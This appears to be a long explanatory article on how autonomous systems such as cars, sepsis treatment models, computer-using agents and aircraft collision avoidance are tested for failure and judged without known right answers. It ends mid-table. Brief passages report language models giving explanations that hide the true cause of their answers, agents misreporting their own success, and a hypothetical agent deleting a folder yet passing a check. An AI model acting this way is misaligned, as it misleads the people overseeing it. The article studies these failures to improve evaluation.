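Adaptive stress testing applies this idea with reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. The tester's policy chooses the next disturbance to the car at each moment, and it is rewarded for causing failures through disturbances that are likely in real operation. The likelihood of a sequence of independent disturbances is the product of their likelihoods, so the search can use the logarithm of each disturbance's likelihood as a reward for that step and add up the rewards.

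*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) describes a pedestrian-crossing scenario based on an earlier study of adaptive stress testing. The tester controls the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of her position and speed. Without these disturbances, the car stops and she crosses safely. Small disturbances are more likely than large ones. The position errors, for example, have a variance of 0.1, or a standard deviation of about 0.3 meters.

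The example with four camera readings shows what the search should find. With normal errors, the likelihood falls with the sum of the squared errors:

| Errors in the four readings (meters) | Average error | Collision? | Likelihood compared with four perfect readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | no | 1 in 7 |
| 2.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | yes | 1 in 79 trillion |
| 1.2, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.6 | yes | 1 in 9 million |
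| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | yes | 1 in 3,000 |

A search for any failure might stop at the single reading that is 2.4 meters off. Engineers would probably dismiss it as a fluke or add a filter to discard readings like it. Adaptive stress testing would keep searching toward the failure in the last row, where the car hits someone although no single reading looks very strange. Discarding outliers wouldn't prevent this, so the engineers would have to change how the car combines its readings or make it leave more room to brake.

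A test can be unfair even when its disturbances are likely. If simulated drivers ignore red lights, many collisions will be unavoidable and therefore weak evidence about the car's decisions. Corso and colleagues describe one study that penalized disturbances that broke a set of driving rules, so the other road users mostly obeyed traffic law.

Delecki and colleagues point out that searches of this kind also tend to settle on a single type of failure. Fixing it may hardly change the overall risk. For example, if the most likely type of failure has a probability of 10 in a million and 100 other types have a probability of 1 in a million each, removing the most likely type lowers the total from 110 in a million to 100. A search that finds no failures doesn't establish safety either, because it may have missed them.

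### Counting failures with importance sampling

With importance sampling, testers make failures common on purpose and then correct for having done so. They draw disturbances from a proposal q(x), a distribution that produces more failures than p(x) does. Each failure then counts in proportion to how likely it would have been in real operation:

P̂ = (1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × Fᵢ

Fᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio p/q is the run's weight. If the proposal makes a particular failure a thousand times as common as it really is, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

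For the four camera readings, a good proposal centers the errors on the most likely failure. Testers draw each error from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 meters instead of zero and the same standard deviation of 0.3. About half of the runs now end in a collision. The weight depends only on the average error m:

w = e^(8 − 26.67m)

Here are six invented runs:

| Average error (meters) | Collision? | Contribution to the sum |
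|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | no | 0 |
| 0.50 | no | 0 |
| 0.57 | no | 0 |
| 0.63 | yes | 0.000151 |
| 0.69 | yes | 0.000030 |
| 0.81 | yes | 0.000001 |

The sum is 0.000182, and dividing by six gives about 30 in a million, close to the true 32. Six runs would usually give a much worse estimate, but about 450 are enough for a typical error of 10 percent. Plain sampling would need 3.2 million runs for the same accuracy.

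The saving depends on a proposal that covers every important way to fail. Suppose the car also brakes hard and gets hit from behind when the average places the pedestrian 0.6 meters too close. The true probability of a crash is now 63 in a million. The proposal centered on errors of +0.6 meters will almost never produce an average of −0.6, so the estimate will stay near 32 in a million. Repeating the test with new random numbers would give nearly the same answer, and the testers might mistake this agreement for accuracy.

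In theory, the estimate is still right on average, because a normal distribution gives every error some probability. But the missing half would come from a single run with an enormous weight, and such a run is too rare to see in practice.

### How accurate the newer methods are

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes this problem in a test with an inverted pendulum, which can fall left or right. An older technique, the cross-entropy method, learned a proposal that pushed the pendulum in only one direction. The method's estimates averaged 54 percent below the true probability and varied little between trials.

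Their own method learns a proposal that depends on the current state, so it can push the pendulum farther in whichever direction it is already leaning. A neural network chooses the distribution of the next disturbance at each step. The weight of a run is then the product of the ratios p/q at all its steps. They gave each method 50,000 runs per trial and averaged the size of the error over ten trials:

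| System | Failures per million runs | Error with plain sampling | Error with the state-dependent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 20 | 81% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 59 | 28% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 22 | 54% | 18% |
| Ground collision avoidance for an F-16 | 66 | 74% | 9% |

The study gave every method the same number of runs, so it measures their accuracy and not how many runs they save. The standard formula gives a rough estimate that plain sampling at the crosswalk would need about 1.3 million runs to reach an average error of 9 percent, some 27 times as many as each method had in the study.

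The reference values are also inexact, because each was estimated from 10 million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs would contain only about 200 failures, so the reference value has a typical error of 7 percent. An error of 6 percent is therefore about as good as this comparison could show.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, reduce the number of simulations needed by building a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts which conditions cause failures. After each round of simulations, the method updates the surrogate and chooses three new conditions to simulate: one where the surrogate's prediction is least certain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one among the likely failures it predicts. The method can then estimate the failure probability by querying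 the surrogate at many points, which takes almost no compute.

They first tried it on three artificial problems with known answers. After 999 runs, the estimates were within 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 percent of the true probabilities. When they fitted the same surrogate to 999 conditions chosen uniformly at random, the errors were 26, 17 and 5 percent. Plain sampling, with up to 252,500 runs, produced no usable estimate on one of the problems.

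They then used images from a flight simulator to test a neural network that finds the runway during a landing. The test varied only the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 images, whereas plain sampling would have found about six misses. After weighting for how often each condition should occur, they estimated a miss rate of 0.58 percent. The true rate is unknown, so the result shows that the method finds many failures quickly but not how accurate the estimate is. Plain sampling would need about 17,000 images to estimate the miss rate with a typical relative error of 10 percent, which would be a worthwhile check if the simulator is fast enough.

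The surrogate is also one more model that can be wrong. For systems that always respond the same way to the same input, this method counts the failures the surrogate predicts, so the estimate won't include a small region of failures between the tested points. Covering the possible conditions is fairly easy when only two of them vary, but much harder when weather, time of day and airport vary too.

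### The test model's errors

All these estimates depend on p(x), which is part of the test model. Moss and colleagues emphasize that their estimate for the runway network depends largely on the assumed mix of approaches. They assumed that approach angles vary around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the real standard deviation were 0.6, approaches more than 1.5 degrees off would be 4.6 times as common, and any failures there would add 4.6 times as much to the estimate.

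For the four camera readings, small changes in the assumptions matter even more:

| Assumption about the camera errors | Collisions per million encounters |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 0.3 meters, independent | 32 |
| Standard deviation of 0.4 meters, independent | 1,350 |
| Standard deviation of 0.3 meters, same error in all four readings | 22,750 |

The last row shows what might happen if errors came mostly from cameras that had slipped in their mounts. Every reading from one camera would then be wrong by the same amount, and averaging would remove none of that error. More simulated runs would only bring the estimate closer to 32 in a million, which is the rate under the simulation's assumptions, not the rate with slipped cameras.

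Testers can at least find out how much an assumption matters without new runs, because importance sampling lets them reweight old runs for a different p(x). This works only if the old runs cover the failures that matter under the new assumption. Testers can use this method for the sensitivity analysis that UN Regulation No. 171 recommends, and report a range instead of a single number.

Such checks only help with assumptions that somebody has thought to question, and testers are least likely to question those they share with the system's designers. Suppose the designers believe that camera errors are independent, which would be a good reason to have the car average four readings. If the testers build the same belief into the simulator, averaging will appear to work well in the tests, and the car will go on the road with a risk about 700 times the estimate. If the testers instead built the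 simulator from their own measurements of real cameras, the two models would disagree, and someone would have to find out why.

A project for the European Space Agency illustrates how easily a system and its tester can share a model. Solenix's *VIVAS Executive Summary Report* (2023) describes a way to test a simulated Mars rover that uses machine learning to recognize interesting objects. Engineers write a simplified formal model of the rover and its surroundings. A model checker uses this formal model to generate test scenarios, which the engineers' software translates into detailed instructions for a simulator. A monitor then checks whether the rover behaved as required. The project demonstrated that the whole process works on two test cases, but the summary does not include the number of faults found.

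The team trained the rover's image recognition with the same simulator it later used for testing. If the simulated rocks have sharper edges than Martian ones, the software can learn to rely on those edges and pass every test, then fail on Mars. The scenarios and the monitor also come from one formal model, so a hazard missing from that model would be missing from both the tests and the checks. This is reasonable for a demonstration of the process, but an actual mission would need images from another source.

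Only evidence from outside both the system and the tester is sure to expose an error they share. This evidence needn't be extensive. Moss and colleagues suggest testing the runway network in a real aircraft, under a representative set of conditions that are safe to fly, and comparing the results with the simulator's. But these flights leave out the dangerous conditions, where the simulator is most needed and hardest to check.

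### Tests written by language models

These tests take a lot of manual work. Someone has to turn a requirement into a scenario, write it in the simulator's format, and read long logs to explain each failure. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes using large language models for all three tasks. In its example, a developer wants to test whether a drone can track a missing person in a forested canyon with changing wind and poor satellite positioning. The language model drafts a structured scenario and converts it for the chosen simulator. If the drone loses the person near dense trees, the language model proposes an explanation based on the recorded data and suggests further tests, such as stronger gusts or an earlier loss of positioning.

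Agrawal and colleagues write that automating this work can reduce validation effort by 50 to 80 percent, but they base this figure on initial interviews with practitioners, not on measurement. AutonomyLens is an early design, and its paper includes no experiments, so there is no evidence yet on how many faults it finds, how often its explanations are right, or how much time it saves. By contrast, the errors of the two sampling methods above have been measured on problems with known or independently estimated answers.

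The time savings seem plausible for translating scenarios between simulators, because a mistake there will often stop the simulation from running. Explanations are riskier. Agrawal and colleagues warn that language models may invent them, misunderstand a scenario or sound too confident about a diagnosis. If the drone lost the person because of both wind and poor positioning, a convincing explanation that mentions only the wind could lead engineers to fix only half of the problem. Agrawal and colleagues therefore want each explanation to cite specific events in the recorded data, and developers to review every output.

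A wrong scenario may be harder to notice than a wrong explanation. If the developer asks for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van and the model places her in plain view, the simulation will run normally and the car will pass the test. Engineers could measure this risk by planting known faults in a system and counting how many the generated tests expose.

Even a tool that wrote every scenario correctly would mainly help with falsification. A language model can suggest situations engineers may not have thought to include, such as a child on a scooter or a fallen branch, but its suggestions don't establish how often those situations occur. To estimate a failure probability, engineers still have to get p(x) from real-world measurements.

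## How can a decision be judged when no one knows the right answer?

Testers can count bad decisions only if they can recognize them. A collision is easy to recognize, but most bad decisions don't end in one. Suppose the car wrongly drives on at the unmarked crossing, where the pedestrian steps out with probability 0.006. In 994 cases out of 1,000 the pedestrian doesn't step out, so anyone judging by the result would approve of driving on and would call a correct stop needless.

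Testers can compare a prediction with what happened, but to judge a decision they would also have to know what the other actions would have led to, which nobody observes. If the car brakes and the pedestrian stays on the curb, she may never have been going to cross, or she may have changed her mind when the car slowed. Testers therefore often lack a test oracle for decisions. Averaging over many encounters helps, but running those encounters can cause serious harm. If the car drove on in all 33,000 encounters that the roadside study needed, it would hit about 198 people.

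We can calculate the right answer at the crossing because we chose the probability and the penalties, but doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, usually can't. They support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels). A patient may die despite receiving the best treatment available. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) explains that choices about these treatments matter a great deal on average, but that their influence on an individual patient is "largely unknowable".

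### Agreement with experts

Experts often disagree, so an expert's answer is an unreliable substitute for a right answer. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians written descriptions of up to six complex sepsis cases. Each case had 14 to 16 possible treatments, and physicians working without AI advice chose, between them, an average of 7.7 different treatments per case. A system that matched one of these physicians would differ from many of the others.

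Sivaraman and colleagues compared physicians' treatment decisions with the ratings of five sepsis experts, who had rated every treatment beforehand. Unaided physicians chose a treatment the panel considered optimal in 47.1 percent of decisions. Using a panel reduces the influence of any one expert's quirks, but it doesn't correct mistakes that all the experts learned in training.

Agreement also penalizes a system for being better than the experts. Suppose the experts choose correctly between two options 80 percent of the time. A system that copies them agrees with them every time. Another system is right 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs. It agrees with them when both are right (0.9 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2), which is 74 percent of the time, so a tester who ranked the two systems by agreement would choose the less accurate one.

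Experts who can't agree on the best action may still agree that some actions are unacceptable. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety analysis from the University of York for identifying decisions that would be undesirable even if the system's world model were perfect. A separate analysis covers errors in the world model that could lead to hazardous decisions. A list of unacceptable decisions works as a partial oracle. Testers can use it to flag a car's decision to accelerate toward a crowd, but not to choose between two reasonable speeds.

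### Checking how decisions change

Metamorphic testing, which the computer scientist T. Y. Chen and his coauthors introduced in 1998, doesn't require a right answer for any single case. Testers change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then check whether it does. At the crossing, they might use these rules:

| Change to the scene | What the car should do |
|---|---|
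| The pedestrian's gray coat becomes red | make the same decision |
| A billboard appears on the far side of the road | make the same decision |
| She stands half a meter closer to the road, still facing it | brake no later than before |
| The road is wet | brake no later than before |

If a car brakes for a woman in gray but drives on when she wears red in an otherwise identical scene, at least one of the decisions is wrong, and the testers don't need to know which. They can also generate thousands of such pairs of scenes automatically.

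In *DeepTest*, Tian, Pei and colleagues (2018) tested three neural networks that steer a car from camera images. They added effects such as rain, fog and blur to the images, checked whether the steering angle stayed about the same, and found thousands of errors. They had to allow small differences because two slightly different angles can both be safe.

A car that never brakes would follow all four rules in the table, so metamorphic testing can reveal inconsistent decisions but can't show that consistent ones are good. The rules can also be wrong. Without the words "still facing it", the third rule would require the car to brake for someone who has just finished crossing and is walking away.

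### Estimating a new policy's results from old decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how well another would have done. Hospitals have many such records, and the method doesn't require trying the new policy on patients.

Let μ be the doctors' policy and π the new one, where π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s. A patient's history τ is the sequence of states and actions, and G(τ) is its result, for example 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. The probability of a history under the new policy is

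P_π(τ) = P(s₀) × Π π(aₜ|sₜ) T(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where Π means multiplying over all steps, P(s₀) is the probability of the starting state and T gives the transition probabilities. The average result of the new policy is the sum of P_π(τ)G(τ) over all possible histories. Multiplying and dividing by the probability of each history under the doctors' policy gives

V(π) = Σ P_μ(τ) × [P_π(τ)/P_μ(τ)] × G(τ)

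This is now an average over histories that the doctors produced, with each result multiplied by a weight. The starting probability and the transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, leaving

w(τ) = Π π(aₜ|sₜ)/μ(aₜ|sₜ)

With N recorded patients, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/N) Σ wᵢGᵢ

Testers used the same kind of weight to count rare failures, but they changed the disturbances rather than the policy. Because T cancels, the method can assess decisions without a model of how patients respond to treatment, so an error in the system's transition probabilities doesn't affect the estimate.

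The drawback is that the weights multiply. Suppose the new policy always picks one particular action, and the doctors pick the same one 80 percent of the time. After one decision, a matching patient counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 patients, and any other patient counts as zero. After n decisions, only a share 0.8ⁿ of the patients still match, and each counts as 1/0.8ⁿ. If a share v of patients would survive under the new policy, the typical error of the estimate is

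√((v/0.8ⁿ − v²)/N)

Here are the results for 10,000 patients with a true survival rate of 80 percent:

| Decisions per patient | Patients who match throughout | Weight of each | Typical error in the survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 1.25 | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 3,277 | 3.1 | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 1,074 | 9.3 | 2.6 points |
| 18 | 180 | 56 | 6.6 points |
| 30 | 12 | 808 | 25 points |

Eighteen decisions cover three days of treatment at four-hour intervals. Weighted importance sampling, a common variant, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. Here it gives the survival rate among the 180 matching patients and reduces the typical error to about 3 points. It is generally slightly biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as the data grow.

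The number of patients who effectively count is called the effective sample size. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) report in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that for one sepsis policy, a cohort of 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen. In our example, 77 percent agreement at each of 18 decisions would be enough to cause a reduction this large. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that the method is most reliable for refining existing practice, because a policy close to the doctors' own matches more of their patients. It is least reliable for the new approaches people most want to evaluate.

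### What the records must contain

Off-policy evaluation also assumes that doctors sometimes took each action the new policy might take, that testers know or can estimate how likely doctors were to take each action, and that future patients will respond like past ones. Most importantly, it assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both the doctors' choices and the results, in the way the pedestrian's glance did at the crossing.

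Suppose a hospital has these invented records for 1,000 patients, with one decision each:

| Condition and treatment | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, no drugs | 500 | 25 |
| Mild, drugs | 100 | 5 |
| Severe, no drugs | 10 | 5 |
| Severe, drugs | 390 | 117 |

Of the 1,000 patients, 15.2 percent died. Testers want to evaluate a policy of never giving drugs. If the records omit severity, the testers see only that 30 of the 510 untreated patients died, or 5.9 percent, so withholding drugs appears to save many lives. If the records include severity, the testers can weight the 500 untreated mild patients to represent all 600 mild patients, and the 10 untreated severe patients to represent all 400 severe patients. Each untreated mild patient then counts as 600/500, or 1.2 patients, and each untreated severe patient counts as 400/10, or 40. The estimated death rate under the policy is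 (25 × 1.2 + 5 × 40)/1,000, or 23 percent, so the policy is clearly harmful.

But this correct answer depends on ten people. If by chance two of them had died instead of five, the estimate would have been 11 percent, and withholding drugs would again have looked better than the doctors' treatment.

Testers can instead predict results with a model, which gives steadier estimates but brings back the model's errors. They can also combine a model with weights. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends reporting several kinds of estimate but warns against treating their agreement as proof, because they share assumptions. If illness severity is missing from the records, for example, every method may be wrong in the same direction.

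### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. Using off-policy evaluation, they estimated that its choices were on average reliably better than those of human doctors.

Komorowski and colleagues started with 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They described each patient by 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, in four-hour steps over up to three days. A computer sorted these descriptions into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. The researchers obtained the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process by counting how often each action led from one state to another. As a precaution, they excluded transitions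 that they had seen fewer than five times. The system earned 100 points if a patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died, and it calculated the policy with the highest expected score.

Researchers built 500 versions of the AI Clinician and used weighted importance sampling to choose the one with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. The system recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30 percent of the time, compared with the doctors' 17 percent. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. This last result is weak evidence, because patients who responded well to ordinary doses may have been less ill at the start.

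Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the original paper's results, a policy of giving no drugs at all also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argued that weighted importance sampling gives almost no weight to a patient whom the AI would have treated very differently from the doctor. The AI can therefore avoid a low score by disagreeing with the doctors in difficult cases, while patients who died despite good care still count against the doctors.

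They also criticized the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The summary of that step may show normal pressure and a vasopressor, so the system could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-drug policy scores well because the method evaluates it using only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They said this can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than the doctors gave. They are right that the two policies are very different. But their explanation implies that the method can give a high score to a policy that would probably kill people, and they don't show that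 the AI Clinician's score is free of subtler versions of the same bias.

Jeter and colleagues had also tried to reproduce the system, and they showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their version recommended no treatment. This is much weaker evidence against the original, because they used their own model with one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both kinds of drug. Komorowski and colleagues objected that a single patient proves nothing, and that earlier trials had found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets. Even a rule as simple as "treat when the pressure is low" is therefore less certain than it looks, which would make metamorphic tests hard to write here.

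Komorowski and colleagues offered two more pieces of evidence. One was a simulation of 2.5 million patients, using their model under the doctors' policy, in which 22.47 percent died, compared with 22.5 percent in reality. This shows little about the AI's policy. A model built by counting what happened to patients under their doctors' care will reproduce the average outcome of that care almost automatically, even if it is wrong about treatments the doctors seldom used.

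They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors chose the recommended action more than 5 percent of the time. They presented this as a safety feature, since the AI doesn't suggest treatments that almost nobody uses. But 5 percent is very little for off-policy evaluation, because if doctors choose an action one time in 20, only one patient in 400 will receive it twice in a row. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a related concern from Jeter and colleagues that rare treatments can have high but noisy estimated values, so the optimizer's curse may lead the system to recommend something dangerous.

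Komorowski and colleagues replied that the system was "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment and that they had tested it only on past data. The controversy is therefore mainly about how much an off-policy estimate can establish. Based on the evidence from both sides, the estimate could justify a careful trial, but not the claim that the AI's decisions were better.

### Tests with doctors

A randomized trial can answer questions that patient records can't, because researchers assign treatments by chance. The public record shows no such trial of the AI Clinician. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a trial registration by Imperial College London, the team first ran the system in shadow mode, showing batches of patient data to off-duty doctors. The next study, XP2, was to run it in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units, with 64 participants. It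 was meant to test feasibility before a large randomized trial of whether patients do better. Another copy of the registration, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), gives a planned completion date of June 2023, a last update in February 2023 and a status of "unknown".

Imperial's researchers have also looked for dangerous recommendations without defining the best one. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) assesses the safety of the AI Clinician against four defined clinical hazards. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a study in a realistic simulated ward. There was no agreed standard for calling a prescription an error, so the study measured whether doctors could spot unsafe advice.

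Sivaraman and colleagues tested a different sepsis model, first on past data and then with doctors. On 6,928 past patients, weighted importance sampling put its policy 2.97 points above the doctors' (95 percent confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). But among complex cases, defined as those where the reasonable treatments varied widely, it was 1.43 points below the doctors' (−4.21 to 1.83). That interval includes zero, so the model may not have been worse than the doctors in complex cases, but its advantage was significantly smaller than in other cases, a difference the overall average did not show.

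In the experiment with written cases, the physicians saw the advice in one of three forms:

| How physicians decided | Share of decisions the panel rated optimal |
|---|---|
| Without AI advice | 47.1% |
| With one recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| With two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| With one to three options to avoid | 42.9% |
| Always following the single recommendation (calculated) | 31.8% |

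Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation alone. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, such as slightly more fluid, which was much more likely to be optimal than a less similar one. However, their improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, and the study involved no patients.

The experiment shows that a policy's score doesn't measure how well a doctor using it would do. For an autonomous system, the relevant figure is 31.8 percent, because nobody would adjust its choices. Zhao similarly argues that, in general, researchers have to test clinicians and AI advice together in a real workflow, because clinicians may accept, change, delay or ignore the advice. *From Protocols to Phenotypes* reports that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation. According to *Intelligent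 Reasoning Cues* (2026), it is unclear whether recommendations learned from today's records can ever lead to better outcomes than doctors achieve.

### The reasons on record

Testers can also look at why a system made a decision. Suppose the car brakes at the crossing just before a pedestrian steps out. The result is excellent, but a reviewer who reads the log finds that the car braked for a plastic bag and never detected her. A crash count would not include this fault. Reviewing the reasons can also show that a decision with a bad result was sound, for example if the car correctly judged a risk to be tiny and was unlucky.

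Judging a decision by its recorded reason works only if that reason drove the choice. The car's log is good evidence if the braking software reads the same list of objects that the log stores. An explanation that a separate program produces afterward is much weaker evidence. For the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues trained such a program to predict when the policy would give each drug, and found that the variables that helped most with the prediction were medically sensible. Jeter and colleagues objected that this didn't show the reasoning behind any individual dose, and Komorowski and colleagues agreed that their method doesn't explain decisions about individual patients.

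The fluent explanations that language models give can also be misleading. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then favored (A) on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Testers can check a stated reason by changing what it cites and seeing whether the decision changes. If the car's stated reason for braking was the bag, they can remove the bag from the recording and run the software again.

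### Learning from successful runs

Software agents, which use language models to operate computers on a person's behalf, leave detailed records of their actions. Judging these records is hard because two correct runs are rarely identical. One may include a loading screen that the other doesn't, so a test that requires an exact sequence of steps will reject correct runs.

*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) proposes learning a task's essential steps from 2 to 10 runs known to have succeeded. Suppose the task is to open a code editor and search for some text. The method merges screenshots that show the same state, using image comparison first and a language model for unclear cases. It then keeps the states that every route to the goal passes through, such as the editor's main window and the search box. A loading screen that appears in only some runs is optional.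 A new run passes if it contains all the essential states in the right order and ends in the right state.

The method was tested on 28 artificial runs involving a code editor extension, which was removed in some runs to simulate a bug. After learning from 3 successful runs, it correctly classified the other 25 (14 failures and 11 successes). It was less good at finding the causes of the failures, identifying 8 of the 11 product bugs and 1 of the 3 agent mistakes.

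For comparison, Sharma and colleagues report that the agent's own claims of success or failure were 82.2 percent accurate. That can't be a share of 25 runs, because 20 correct claims would be 80 percent and 21 would be 84, so the two figures may not come from the same count. The sample is also so small that even if the method missed 19 percent of failed runs, it would catch all 14 about one time in 20.

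The method allows any extra steps between the essential ones, which is a bigger problem for safety. An agent that opened the editor, deleted a folder and then ran the search would pass. The method can also be too strict. If all the example runs opened the editor from the Start menu, that step would count as essential, and an agent that used a keyboard shortcut would fail. Fixing the first problem would require a separate list of forbidden actions, and more varied examples would help with the second.

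### Language models as judges

Many developers ask a language model to read the record of an agent's run and judge whether the agent did well. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) explains why this is difficult when the agent operates a computer. A run can have hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals, and the judge has to work out which subgoal each step serves, whether that subgoal is achievable at that point and whether the step makes progress. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists typical errors that judges make, including preferring longer runs and failing to notice that the agent passed the wrong values to a tool.

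Some results are encouraging. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests whether phone assistants respect a user's preferences, compared a language model's verdicts with human ones on 100 runs and found that they agreed on 95.7 percent of the written criteria. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. But each run had only one human reviewer, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. A second language model gave nearly the same verdicts as the first, although two such models can miss the same errors. Judging specific written criteria is also easier than judging whether the agent chose well.

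*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how a judge can appear to detect faults that its input doesn't reveal. Mohammadi built an artificial customer support desk with 400 runs and created faulty runs by inserting one bad step into correct ones. The judge, a fairly small model with 14 billion parameters, received only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge's input was identical for the faulty and correct versions. It still flagged between 34 and 76 percent of these faults, but only because it flagged the same share of correct runs.

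Mohammadi therefore takes the share of faulty runs that the judge flags and subtracts the share of the correct originals that it flags. The judge flagged 84 percent of runs with faults that spoiled the outcome, but the difference was only 39 percentage points. It flagged 45 percent of runs with faults that left the outcome intact, and the difference was 5 points. A larger model that was given every step would probably do better, but developers should measure it the same way.

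Small error rates can matter when developers use a judge to choose between agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which collected 931 phone-agent runs to test such judges, reports that misjudging even 10 to 15 percent of runs can change the ranking substantially. The effect depends on whether the errors favor one agent. Suppose agent A succeeds in 60 percent of its runs and agent B in 55 percent. If the judge gets 10 percent of each agent's successes and 10 percent of its failures wrong, A appears to succeed in 58 percent and B in 54, so A still ranks first. If the judge instead rejects 10 percent of A's successes and accepts 10 percent of B's failures, perhaps because B writes longer and more confident reports, A drops to 54 percent and B rises to 59.5, which reverses the ranking.

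## What happens when both questions are put to one system?

Researchers have checked both the model and the decisions for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, insulin controllers tested on simulated patients, and a language model that manages a portfolio. The results of the two checks mostly agreed for the insulin controllers. The other two systems had good overall results, and researchers found their faults only by checking more closely.

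### ACAS X

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and assumes the pilot responds after five seconds. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instructions instead of TCAS. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the other crew, but its logic didn't allow this.

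ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, treats pilots' responses as uncertain. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the US aviation standards body RTCA accepted it as the replacement in September 2018. ACAS X chooses its advice without human help, but a pilot has to carry it out.

The system model is a Markov decision process. A state includes the two aircraft's relative position, their speeds and the previous advice. The actions are to stay silent or to issue advice such as "do not climb". The designers gave a large cost to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Advice has a small cost, and there are further costs for reversing or strengthening it. The expected cost of action a in state s is

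Q(s, a) = C(a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

where C(a) is the immediate cost and V(s′) is the lowest expected cost from the next state. A computer starts at the moment of a possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backward. Suppose a near collision costs 10,000 and advice costs 10. If advice would reduce the chance of a near collision from 0.4 to 0.1 percent, silence costs 40 and advice costs 10 + 10, so the system should speak up. If the chance is only 0.05 percent to begin with, silence costs 5 and is the better choice.

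In 2012, the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. It produced a table of scores, which the aircraft's system looks up once a second based on its estimate of where both aircraft are. When the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be best to wait and see which one ends up higher, because early advice might send a pilot the wrong way. This result surprised many TCAS experts.

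To find out whether the decision model was good enough, the developers tested the table on encounters that the model had not generated. They replayed more than 100,000 radar recordings of encounters that had triggered TCAS alerts. They also used a statistical encounter model learned from US radar data, simulations of particular procedures such as parallel landings, and difficult cases from earlier tests of TCAS. These sources are separate from the decision model but not fully independent of it, because MIT's Lincoln Laboratory worked on both the decision model and the encounter model.

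The simulated decisions were better than those of TCAS on all three sets of encounters that *Adaptive Stress Testing* lists:

| Set of encounters | Number | Near collisions per million with TCAS | With ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US encounter model | 6.0 million | 218 | 174 | 20% |
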